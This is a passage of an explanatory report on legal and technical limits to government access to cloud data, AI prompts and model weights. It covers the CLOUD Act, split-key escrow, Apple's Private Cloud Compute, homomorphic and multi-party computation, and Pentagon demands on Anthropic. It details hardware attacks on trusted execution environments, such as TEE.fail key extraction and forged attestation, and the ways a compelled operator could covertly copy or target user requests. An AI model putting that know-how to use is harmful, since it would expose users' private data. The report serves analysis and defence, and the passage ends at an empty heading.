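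Other countries claim similar powers. Belgian courts have ordered Yahoo and Skype to produce data stored abroad. Britain has a statute for overseas production orders, and an EU regulation lets a court in one member state order a provider in another to produce evidence wherever it is stored, as Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* points out.

### How much a conflicting law helps

OVHcloud's experience with the French law was not unusual. In 1968 an American appeals court required a bank to hand over records held in Germany. The court weighed factors including each country's interests and the hardship to the bank, and noted that disclosure would expose the bank to a lawsuit in Germany but not to criminal punishment.

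Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement such as a treaty. But the European Commission told the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case that companies may sometimes transfer data on other grounds, including important reasons of public interest. An American judge could therefore doubt that the GDPR prohibits a particular disclosure.

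The CLOUD Act created a specific right to object when complying with an order would break foreign law, but it applies only to the laws of countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. The University of Cologne scholars found that only Britain and Australia had signed one by early 2025, so a company in Germany could not use this objection.

A company that relies on a conflicting law can still fetch the data and is asking a judge to excuse it from doing so. The judge may ask how often anyone enforces that law. Such laws are therefore useful in litigation but a poor basis for saying "we cannot comply".

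### Four ways to run a cloud in Europe

An American company can serve European customers from its own local data centre, through a local subsidiary or trustee, or by licensing its software to a separately owned operator.

With the first option, an American court can order the company to retrieve the data. Using a subsidiary usually adds no real barrier. The Cologne scholars concluded that an American parent controls data held by a subsidiary it can instruct, so a US court could order the parent to give those instructions and punish it for failing to do so. The subsidiary's German directors might refuse to comply, but then the customer depends on their courage and on German law.

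According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, a senator at a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025 asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened. Other American cloud companies are subject to the same law, so they could not give that guarantee either.

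As of 2025, Amazon's cloud division reported that it had not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began counting in 2020. The two companies' statements suggest that such disclosures are rare for large customers, but they are not evidence that either company would be unable to make one.

Microsoft and Amazon have since offered European customers more separation. Microsoft announced its Sovereign Public Cloud in June 2025. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle* reports Microsoft's promise that data will stay in Europe, European staff will control access, and customers will have full control of encryption. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, run by European staff and German companies that Amazon owns.

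Microsoft could hand over only ciphertext if the customer really held the keys outside Microsoft's systems. BornCity therefore goes too far in dismissing Microsoft's promises on the ground that Microsoft would have to hand over the data if a government demanded it. The European staff are a weaker safeguard than the keys, because they work for a group whose parent company can instruct them. Even customer-held keys do not protect a file while Microsoft's servers are processing it.

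### The German trustee

Microsoft had tried a more radical separation a decade earlier. From 2016 its German cloud stored data in two German data centres, where T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access as a trustee. Microsoft's engineers could reach customers' data only if T-Systems or the customer let them.

Schwartz (2018) calls this a "data trust" cloud in *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*. He argues that encryption and the law of trusts together bring the data under the trustee's national law, so foreign customers can in effect avoid American access rules. Microsoft helped fund his research, but his argument follows from the control test, because Microsoft had neither kind of control if it had neither the keys nor the right to demand them.

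Two weaknesses remained. Microsoft still wrote the software, so a court could have tried to order it to write an altered version, as Judge Pym ordered Apple to do in the San Bernardino case. T-Systems could refuse to install an update, but only if it had reason to suspect the update. Deutsche Telekom also controlled T-Mobile in the United States, so American authorities had a company they could put pressure on, although a US subsidiary does not by itself give American courts general jurisdiction over its foreign parent.

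Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the German cloud in 2018 and closed it in 2021. It therefore never became clear how an American court would have treated the trustee.

### A separately owned operator

In the last arrangement, the American company supplies software and another company runs the whole service. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's cloud software, and S3NS, a Thales company, runs Google's. An American court cannot order Microsoft to instruct Bleu's staff, because Microsoft does not own Bleu.

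A government can still order the software maker to change its updates, so the operator has to decide whether to trust each one. The operator can compare an update with what other customers receive, which would help expose a version made only for Europe. It can also refuse all updates, but its servers will gradually become easier to hack.

| Structure | Whom a US court can order to produce data | Who writes the updates | Who can hold the keys outside the US company's control |
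|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centre of a US company | The company | The company | The customer |
| Local subsidiary | The parent, which can instruct the subsidiary | The parent | The customer |
| Local trustee | The US company, which needs the trustee's help | The US company | The trustee or the customer |
| Separately owned operator | The operator, if it has enough ties to the US | The US software maker | The operator or the customer |

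The condition in the last row matters because American courts can claim power over a foreign company on fairly slight grounds. The Cologne opinion cites a trademark dispute in which a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against a German software company that had no American office, but had a website in English and 156 American customers. The lawsuit was connected with those sales, so the ruling does not make every small exporter subject to orders for all its data. But a court has stronger grounds for claiming power over a trustee or operator that also sells to Americans.

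Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets intelligence agencies demand foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate warrant for each target. In 2022 a data centre challenged such a demand, and the surveillance court agreed that the law did not cover the data centre. In 2024 Congress extended the law to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

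Moving data abroad can also expose it to collection that needs no company's help. Under a presidential order of 1981, the National Security Agency may gather foreigners' communications outside the United States in this way, and it has confirmed that it exploits weaknesses in telecommunications systems to do so. A trustee's right to refuse an order does not prevent this, so the data still needs strong encryption.

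### A key with holders in three countries

Suppose an American company stores customers' encrypted archives in Germany through a German subsidiary, and any two of three key shares can open them. The parent holds one share in the United States, the subsidiary holds one in Germany, and an unrelated escrow company, which looks after keys for others, holds the third in Canada.

An American court orders the parent to open an archive. The parent uses its own share and instructs the subsidiary to use the second. Those two shares open the archive, and the Canadian company never learns of the order. Although the shares are held in three countries, the design fails against the government most customers would worry about first, because that government can reach two of them through the parent.

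If a German court orders the subsidiary to help, the archive stays encrypted because the subsidiary has only one share of the key and cannot instruct its parent. German police could also seize the servers, but they would get only ciphertext.

A Canadian court can reach the escrow company's share. If the American group also sells services in Canada, the court might follow the OVHcloud ruling and claim power over the parent too. A Quebec court has decided that TD Bank had enough control over a foreign subsidiary to produce its records. On that reasoning, the Canadian court could order the use of all three shares, though it might struggle to punish a parent with no staff or property in Canada.

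The company can repair the design by giving the shares to three unrelated escrow companies, one in each country, and keeping none itself.

| Order from | Parent, subsidiary and Canadian company hold the shares | Three unrelated companies hold the shares |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 shares: archive opens | 1 share: archive stays closed |
| Germany | 1 share: archive stays closed | 1 share: archive stays closed |
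| Canada | 1 share, or 3 if the court can also compel the parent | 1 share: archive stays closed |

If one government forbids its local company to take part, the other two can still open the archive for the customer.

The repaired design depends on the contracts as well as the mathematics. If the parent can require the escrow companies to use their shares whenever it asks, it still has legal control, and a court can order it to ask. The contracts should let only the customer make that request. The escrow companies also need to be separate from one another in practice. If the German one has a large American business, an American court may be able to reach its share as well.

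Two governments can still open an archive by working together. An American investigator could ask Germany for help under a treaty, and a German court could then order the German company to use its share. Customers who want absolute secrecy will see this as a defect, but for others it may be the best feature of the design. Police can still get evidence of a serious crime, but only if authorities in two countries agree. The process will be slow unless both governments prioritize the request, as France offered to do for Canada.

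A court could still order the parent to change its software to copy an archive the next time the customer opens it. The customer can reduce this risk by running the decryption program on its own machines and accepting only versions listed in a public log. A developer storing model weights this way would also have to check whether export rules allowed it to send them abroad.

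## Running AI servers that their own operators cannot look into

Customers can open an encrypted archive on their own machines, but few own a computer that could run a large AI model. They send their prompts to a developer's servers, which need readable text to compute an answer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the company's AI servers, gives this as the reason for not using full end-to-end encryption. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, but it was too slow for large models, according to *PCC*, a review of Apple's design by the security company Trail of Bits.

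On an ordinary server, the developer's staff can access the text while the model processes it. Apple says this can happen by accident, for example when a new software version starts recording prompts, or when an engineer who logs in to fix an outage copies user data along with other data. A government could also order the engineer to copy user data deliberately. Apple, Google and Meta have built AI servers that are meant to have no operator access, which is any way for the staff who run a server to read or change what happens inside it.

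### Hiding a program from the machine's owner

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts whatever the protected program writes to main memory and stops other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. Intel's main version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia has added a similar mode to the graphics processors that run many AI models. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that this divides roles among the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data.

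The user also has to know which program is inside, so the hardware provides attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running.

1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
2. The protected program makes a key pair and keeps the private key inside the protected area.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key.
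4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the measurement with those of the versions it accepts. If they match, it encrypts its data to the public key.

If the operator changes a single line of the program, the measurement changes and the device sends nothing. But the measurement only identifies the program, so someone still has to read the program to find out what it does with the data. The check also fails if anyone extracts the key that signs the statements.

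### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that when a user asks an iPhone to summarise a long email, Apple sends the task to its servers, that the phone doesn't tell the user, and that there is no setting to keep everything on the device.

1. Alice's phone shows Apple that it may use the service and gets a long-lived token. It later exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens, which work like admission tickets.
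2. The phone asks for available servers through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees Alice's network address but can't read the request. Apple receives the request without the address.
3. Apple's load balancer, which shares out the work, offers a small set of servers. The phone checks each one's certificate and attestation, and confirms that its measurement appears in Apple's public, append-only log.
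4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. The load balancer has no key.
5. A gateway checks the one-time token. A server then decrypts the email, runs the model and returns the summary.
6. The server deletes the request. It also encrypts its storage with random keys that it replaces at every restart, so anything left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

Apple uses blind signatures to check that a token is genuine without learning whose it is. The phone disguises the token's number before Apple signs it and removes the disguise afterwards. Real tokens use enormous numbers, but the arithmetic also works modulo 33, where Apple could sign a number by raising it to the seventh power and anyone could check the signature by cubing it.

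- Alice's phone picks the token number 5 and the random number 2. It sends Apple 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33.
- Apple signs the 7. The result, 7⁷ modulo 33, is 28.
- The phone divides 28 by its random number and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ = 2,744, which is 5 modulo 33.

Apple saw 7 and 28 when it issued the token, but it sees 5 and 14 when the phone uses it. A different token number and random number could also have produced the 7, so Apple can't match the two pairs. The signatures use RSA, one of the methods that the discoveries of December 2026 may affect. Someone who broke RSA could forge tokens, but still couldn't tell from the signatures who had received which token.

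### What Apple removed from the servers

Apple set five requirements for the system.

| Requirement | Meaning | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing | Deletion after each answer, new storage keys at each restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Protection comes from the technology and not from staff policy | Servers run only code on a signed list, and outside components have no keys |
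| No privileged runtime access | Staff cannot bypass the protections, even in an emergency | No remote login or debugging tools |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can attack one chosen user without attacking the system widely | Relay, blind signatures, limited sets of servers |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can check which software is running and study it | Public log, published software |

To meet them, Apple left out tools that data centres normally depend on. An engineer cannot open a remote command line on one of these servers, attach a debugger or load new code while it is running. The server has no general logging system and can send out only measurements and log entries that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance.

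Servers are harder to run when their operators can't look into them. Trail of Bits points out that engineers may not notice when the model starts to perform badly on new kinds of request, because they can't see the requests. Monitoring for misuse becomes harder for the same reason.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual version of the server that lets researchers run its software on a Mac. Apple has also published the source code of some important parts and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

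### The odds of reaching one person

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may break into a few of the servers by hand, so it designed the system to keep the attacker from then steering Alice's requests to them.

Take a made-up example with 10,000 servers, of which an attacker has compromised 10. Alice's phone encrypts each request so that 40 servers, chosen at random, can read it. The chance that at least one of the 40 is compromised is

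1 − (1 − 10/10,000)⁴⁰ = 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039, or about 4%.

These figures are illustrative and do not come from Apple. The attacker also needs the request to reach the compromised server. If the load balancer picks one of the 40 servers at random, the chance of that is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. It rises to the full 4% if the attacker also controls the load balancer and always picks a compromised server when the set includes one.

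If each request has a 4% chance of being exposed and Alice sends 100 requests, each with a new random set, the chance that at least one of them is exposed is about 98%. However, the attacker would see only a small random sample of everybody's requests and would have to recognise hers from the text. That may be easy, because although Apple can strip identifying details from the data around a request, an email to Alice usually has her name in it.

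Apple says that outsiders can check the load balancer's choices statistically for signs of steering. Trail of Bits doubts that this would catch an attacker who controlled both the load balancer and some servers, because the attacker could probably fake the statistics. IronCore Labs, a company that sells data protection software, says that if a government compelled Apple to target users, Apple could not single out a user by network address but could still target a region.

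### The extension to Google Cloud

Until 2026 the service ran only on Apple's chips. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that its most demanding AI tasks would run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors with TDX. Google's Titan chip checks that each machine starts up correctly. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the host machine, the part that a cloud provider normally keeps to itself.

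Apple kept the same five requirements but had to adapt them to hardware it doesn't make. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, so a genuine Intel processor in a machine outside the ledger would not qualify. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation must rest on at least two separate roots of trust, meaning signing keys from independent manufacturers. An attacker who compromised Intel, Nvidia or Google alone could not break the chain of trust (InfoQ, 2026). Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved. The protections were not all in place at the start, and Apple planned to complete them over the summer.

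Using two manufacturers protects users well against a thief or a dishonest employee at one of them. It protects them less against an order from the US government, because Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American. Under the reach rule for divided keys, the four companies would count as shares within one authority's reach.

The arrangement also adds components that are hard for outsiders to inspect. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how Nvidia's protection works from incomplete descriptions, because only one part of the system was open source.

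### Rivals and audits

Google announced its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It uses Google's AI chips, and a relay hides users' network addresses. NCC Group, a security company that reviewed the system for Google, found that timing differences at the relay could identify users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the relay at once. The reviewers also concluded that Google had limited the exposure of user data well, except in the case where Google as a whole decided to expose it. That exception is important for access demands because an order can be addressed to the whole organisation.

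In 2025, Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp, which is designed to let an AI model summarise people's messages without Meta reading them. It runs on AMD and Nvidia hardware and, like Apple's service, uses a relay and anonymous credentials. WhatsApp's messages are end-to-end encrypted, so before this feature existed they were never readable on a Meta server. Turning it on creates a new place where authorities could try to obtain a user's messages through a legal order, even if the server is well protected.

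Smaller services rent protected hardware instead of building their own. Phala Network, for example, offers tools for running ordinary software inside Intel's TDX, which other companies have used to host AI models. Customers of these services have to rely on the chip makers' attestation and on whoever owns the building that houses the hardware.

Outsiders have examined Apple's service more closely. EY (2026) audited how Apple inspects and certifies new servers, and found that the controls for this process had worked over the year to April 2026. Some of the servers are in data centers run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. The auditors did not examine physical security there, although Apple's guarantees depend on it.

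Dittmar and colleagues took apart the software on Apple's devices and sent the service more than 40,000 requests. They confirmed that it broadly follows the published design, and the answers showed no trace of earlier requests. They also found several faults in the handling of tokens:

- A one-time token worked between two and five times.
- Tokens copied from another Mac were accepted, though Apple's documentation describes a check that should have linked the two kinds of token.
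- The servers skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code.
- The server that processes a request receives enough token data to tell which requests belong together.

Most of these faults weaken Apple's control over who uses the service, and none of them let the researchers read anyone's prompt. The last fault matters more for privacy, because an altered server could gather one device's requests into a profile. The skipped check also shows the risk of relying on published source code, since the running system behaved differently. Dittmar and colleagues reported everything to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

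### Physical attacks for less than $1,000

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected hardware: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, put the cost of the devices for the first two at $50 to $1,000. Those two attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

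The TEE.fail attack works on DDR5, the current type of memory. The *TEE.fail* poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues says hobbyists could carry it out for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, where earlier work had cited about $170,000. The attacker has to open the machine and control its operating system, but the attack itself takes minutes.

It exploits a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. From these patterns the researchers recovered the following:

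| Manufacturer | Result |
|---|---|
| Intel | Keys that sign attestations, from a machine with every security update |
| AMD | Signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a newer feature designed to hide ciphertext |
| Nvidia | A valid attestation for AI work that was running with no protection at all |

The Intel result is the most damaging. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a statement that any computer is a genuine protected server running approved software. A user's device would accept the signature and encrypt its data in a form the attacker can decrypt. Chuang and colleagues showed this with Phala's tools, including an application that serves an AI chatbot. They did not report an attack on Apple's chips.

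The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, meaning the company never promised to prevent them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix. Customers could reasonably have expected more, because NVIDIA had told developers that the protected area blocks cloud providers "or anyone with physical access to the servers".

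Schneier objects that this hardware is supposed to protect against physical access. Whether he is right depends on whom the customer fears. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that cloud companies guard their buildings, so an outsider would find it hard to get near a server with the equipment. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. But a company that says it cannot read its users' prompts is making a claim about itself, and it has both the physical access and the control of the operating system that the attack needs. Police would also have physical access if they seized the machines.

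Existing processors will stay vulnerable because the encryption is built into the chip, and Intel has told the researchers that a software update can't change it. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Apple's ledger of Google machines does roughly this. It stops a forger who steals a key from a server outside the ledger, but it doesn't stop the people who maintain a listed machine from attacking that machine.

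Some attacks don't require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

### What an operator under orders could do

If a government ordered Apple to hand over a named user's requests from last month, Apple could answer that its servers were designed not to keep them. It could also truthfully say that no engineer can log in and watch new requests arrive. An order to change the system would be harder for Apple to resist.

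| Order | Could Apple comply? | Who might find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over old requests | No, if the servers deleted them as designed | Nobody needs to, since there is nothing to hand over |
| Log in to a running server | No, because the software has no means of doing so | Nobody needs to |
| Tamper with some servers by hand | Possibly, but they would receive only a random share of requests | Data centre staff and inspectors |
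| Certify a false server | Possibly, since Apple controls the certificates | Perhaps nobody outside Apple |
| Release server software that copies requests | Yes | Researchers who study the log |
| Send altered software to the user's phone | Yes | Perhaps nobody |

The certificates are a weakness because, on its own hardware, Apple designs the chip, certifies the server, writes the software and runs the log. Trail of Bits notes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". An outside observer watches part of Apple's server certification process, so a false certificate would require deceiving that observer or getting around the process.

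A cloud provider that hosts someone else's protected servers could receive a separate order. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at a company that uses such hardware, argues that an order could force the provider to tamper with the firmware or settings it supplies when a protected machine starts. The author found that customers of Google's ordinary cloud could not fully check either. The open-source host software that Google and Apple built is meant to close this gap for Apple's service. The author also suspects that Intel and AMD keep copies of the root keys for every processor they sell, and that a national security letter could obtain them. He admits that this is speculation, and he overstates the power of these letters, which cover a limited set of customer records. A government would need a different kind of order to get a chip maker's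 keys.

The same essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze thinks it is unrealistic to remove the host from the parties a customer has to trust, and describes the real purpose as making compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". This is a more modest claim than saying disclosure is impossible, and the physical attacks support it. An order would have to involve several companies, or many people in a guarded building, and any of them might reveal it.

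### Orders to the signer

The company that signs the software has the most power to give itself access to users' requests. Every phone trusts any server whose software measurement is in the log, and Apple decides what goes into the log. If a court ordered Apple to write a release that copied requests, Apple could sign it, add it to the log and install it on every server, and the servers' attestations would still be correct.

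Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small model of this problem, based on a newer use of Apple's servers in which the servers process a photo's raw data to certify that it came from a real camera. The researchers wrote two versions of an image-processing server and put both in a test log. A client program checked the attestations, accepted both servers and received identical pictures from them for all 27 test photos. One server had secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could rebuild a small copy of the photo almost perfectly. They did not test Apple's real servers and have no evidence that Apple does anything like this. The result was expected, since they had approved the data-keeping server themselves. It shows that neither the phone's check nor the server's output would reveal such a change, so users depend on people who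 read the software.

Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or when a relevant software update comes out, whichever is sooner. A compelled release might therefore run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it. Researchers would then have to work backwards from the compiled program, because Apple publishes only part of the source code and outsiders can't rebuild the software to compare it.

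A release of this kind could also undo the protection against targeting. The relay and the blind signatures hide Alice from the systems that route her request, but the program that answers it has to read the text. An altered version of that program could search every request for her name or email address and copy only the matches. The government would receive only Alice's requests, but the search would cover everyone's, which is a much broader intrusion than a wiretap on one line.

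The least conspicuous way to get Alice's prompts is to alter her phone's operating system instead of the servers. Apple also writes that system, which checks the attestation and encrypts the request. An altered version could copy her prompts before encrypting them, or skip the check and send them to a server the government chose. Researchers might never see a version sent only to her unless Apple logged its phone software as strictly as its server software.

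## Why end-to-end encryption does not work for model weights

Apple built its AI servers to hide a user's request from the company that runs the model. Hiding the model from its own developer is harder. A developer that wants to be as unable to comply as Signal might hope to encrypt its weights and have nothing useful to hand over, but there is a simple argument against this:

1. End-to-end encryption works only if the service can do its job without the content, as Signal's server can.
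2. An AI developer needs the content. It adjusts the weights over and over to train a model, and calculates with them to test, correct or serve it.
3. So whenever the developer does any of this, some machine under its control has the weights in usable form.
4. Whoever controls that machine can copy the weights, and a court can order them to.

With model weights, the developer is in the position of a Signal user rather than Signal itself. End-to-end encryption doesn't stop a user from reading her own messages, and it doesn't protect them from an access order addressed to her.

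Developers can encrypt stored weights, so that someone who steals a disk gets only ciphertext. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and it keeps them in memory for as long as it answers requests. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that the leading American developers have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sold access. A popular model's weights are therefore readable in memory on many machines all day. The developer also has the key to the stored copy, since it uses that key every time it starts a server.

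Two kinds of cryptography are meant to let a machine calculate with weights it cannot read. Protected hardware still needs readable weights, but it is designed to keep the machine's operator from accessing them.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

In a toy version of homomorphic encryption, Alice picks a secret key, 1,009. To encrypt a digit, she adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key.

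- 3 becomes 3 + 20 + 5 × 1,009 = 5,068.
- 2 becomes 2 + 10 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,075.

She sends both results to a server whose model has two weights, 2 and 1. The server multiplies each encrypted number by a weight and adds the products, which is most of the work in a real model too:

2 × 5,068 + 1 × 7,075 = 17,211.

Alice divides this by her key, which leaves a remainder of 58, and reads the last digit, 8. That is correct, because 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. The server never had her numbers or the answer in unencrypted form.

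The random padding grows as the server calculates. If the server multiplies the two encrypted numbers together, Alice gets a remainder of 276, which ends in the correct digit, 6. If it then multiplies the result by 5,068 again, the answer should be 18, so Alice should get a last digit of 8. She gets a 4 instead, because the padding is now larger than the key.

Recent experiments with language models use an encryption scheme called CKKS, which allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers with a slow operation called bootstrapping. CKKS can add and multiply but cannot divide or compute exponentials directly, so researchers approximate the parts of the model that need those operations.

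Fan, Chen and colleagues ran a Meta model with 8 billion weights this way in September (*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, 2026). Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues reported faster results for the same model (*TurboFHE*, 2026). Both used prompts of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| System | Nvidia processors | Time to read the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| THOR, an earlier method, as tested by Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 1,651.9 seconds |
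| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |
| Sylph, a rival system, by its developers' figures | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 20 seconds |

These times cover only reading the prompt. The model must then do more calculations for every token of its answer. *Cachemir* (2026) adapts homomorphic encryption to this stage, also for models of up to 8 billion weights. *ENSI* (2025) handles much longer inputs (2,048 tokens), but with a model of only 700 million weights. The best commercial models are probably far larger than any of these.

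*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that an unencrypted model with 8 billion weights took 1.9 seconds per query, or about a quarter of a second per query when it handled eight together. That is roughly 50 to 360 times faster than the encrypted model on one H100. The tasks and hardware differed, and the real gap is larger because the unencrypted times include writing an answer. A rough calculation puts the gap in the thousands. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes of memory per second, so it can read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights in about 5 milliseconds. Even if the unencrypted model took ten times as long to read the prompt, the encrypted model would be about 1,900 times slower.

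Homomorphic encryption is quickly getting faster, so it would be unwise to base the argument on its slowness. The more lasting problem is that these systems encrypt the prompt and leave the weights readable. Alice's server held its weights, 2 and 1, in readable form throughout. Fan and colleagues state that their server has the unencrypted weights and that they do not try to protect them. Even if homomorphic encryption required no extra computation, a developer using it this way could still hand over its model.

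A developer could encrypt the weights as well. The answers would then also be encrypted, and anyone with the key to decrypt them could decrypt the weights too. If the developer holds that key, it has gained nothing. If several outsiders each hold a share of the key, they must help decrypt every answer, and the developer relies on them to refuse to decrypt the weights.

Training would also have to run under encryption, or the developer would have the readable weights from the start. At the speed You et al. measured, one H100 would need about 23,000 years to process a trillion tokens of training text, not counting the calculations that adjust the weights.

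### Calculating with divided weights

Multi-party computation comes closer to what a developer would need. Several servers each hold a share of every weight, and they run the model without combining the shares.

Suppose one weight is 42, and two companies hold the shares 59 and 80, which add up to 42 modulo 97. To multiply the weight by 2, each company doubles its own share modulo 97. They get 21 and 63, which add up to 84, the right answer, and neither company has learned the weight.

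The calculation gets harder when the user's input is secret too. If the weight is a₁ + a₂ and the input is b₁ + b₂, their product includes a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. The first company has a₁ and b₁, and the second has a₂ and b₂, so neither can compute either term alone. They have to exchange disguised numbers throughout the calculation. Fan and colleagues identify this communication as a main source of the method's overhead. They also point out that the method relies on the parties not colluding, which is the same weakness that the reach rule measures for divided keys.

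*FuseFSS* (2026) tested a two-server version on BERT-large, a model of about 340 million weights that analyses text but does not write it. To read 128 tokens, the servers took about 3 seconds, exchanged 2.4 gigabytes of data and used 37 gigabytes of key material prepared in advance for that request alone. Over a long-distance link of 400 megabytes per second, the data exchange alone would take about 6 seconds.

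Those figures are a problem for a developer that wants the parties holding shares to be in different countries. Adding more parties slows the work further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), the time to run one small neural network rose from 72 milliseconds with two parties to 268 with five, even without any network communication.

The developer would also have the whole model during training. It could train normally, divide the finished weights among independent companies and delete the original, but it would then need those companies' help for every test and correction. One forgotten backup would defeat the arrangement, because anyone with an order could demand that backup.

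### Four demands behind the Pentagon's threat

Suppose a developer solved all these problems and nobody could copy its weights. A government could still order it to run the model.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, and use Claude without the company's agreement. The Pentagon had accepted the contract's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth directed that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

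Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the act's reach depends on what the government demands. Title I lets the president put a government order ahead of a company's other orders, require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government has used the first power routinely, but the other two are largely untested.

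Priority service is the easiest demand to justify because the Pentagon would get the same Claude as other customers, only sooner. Anthropic and the Pentagon were not arguing about this demand.

A demand for Claude without the contractual limits is harder to judge. The government could argue that the weights and abilities are the same, so it is only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. The regulations generally let a company reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override that. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government, though he agrees with the analyst Charlie Bullock that neither side is certain to win.

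Retraining Claude to remove its built-in restrictions looks much more like making a new product. Some federal agencies believe the act lets the government force a company to supply things it doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, counters that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The government's best textual argument is that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. Anthropic could also object that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects, but the courts have not settled whether training a model is speech.

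The nearest precedents are the iPhone cases. In the Brooklyn case, Judge Orenstein sided with Apple partly because Congress had not granted the power the government wanted. The government would have a stronger case here, because the Defense Production Act expressly gives the president power to compel companies.

Rozenshtein does not discuss a demand for a copy of the weights, and the Defense Production Act seems poorly suited to one. The act originally let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. President Biden used another part of the act to make AI companies report on their weights, a much smaller demand than handing them over. The Pentagon could try the allocation power or a compelled contract, but it would have to explain why a company that sells access to a model must supply the model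 itself.

A lock against copying helps with only one of these demands.

| Demand | Effect of a lock that prevents copying | What the developer would have to give up to be unable to comply |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Stops it, if the lock also binds the developer | Every readable copy, and the means to make one |
| Priority service | None | The ability to choose whose requests run first |
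| Service without usage limits | None | The ability to decide who may use the model and for what |
| Retraining | None, unless it also prevents changes to the weights | The ability to change the model, including to fix faults |

Protection against copying is still valuable. A government with its own copy could run and retrain the model without limits and without anyone's permission. If it instead has to order the developer to provide a service, the developer knows about the order and can challenge it, and the service can stop when the order ends.

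The government can also reasonably complain that a supplier that limits how the armed forces may use its product is making decisions that voters might expect elected officials to make. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules for military AI, and he suggests that Anthropic would then be far more comfortable selling to the Pentagon.

### Whether the threat still stands

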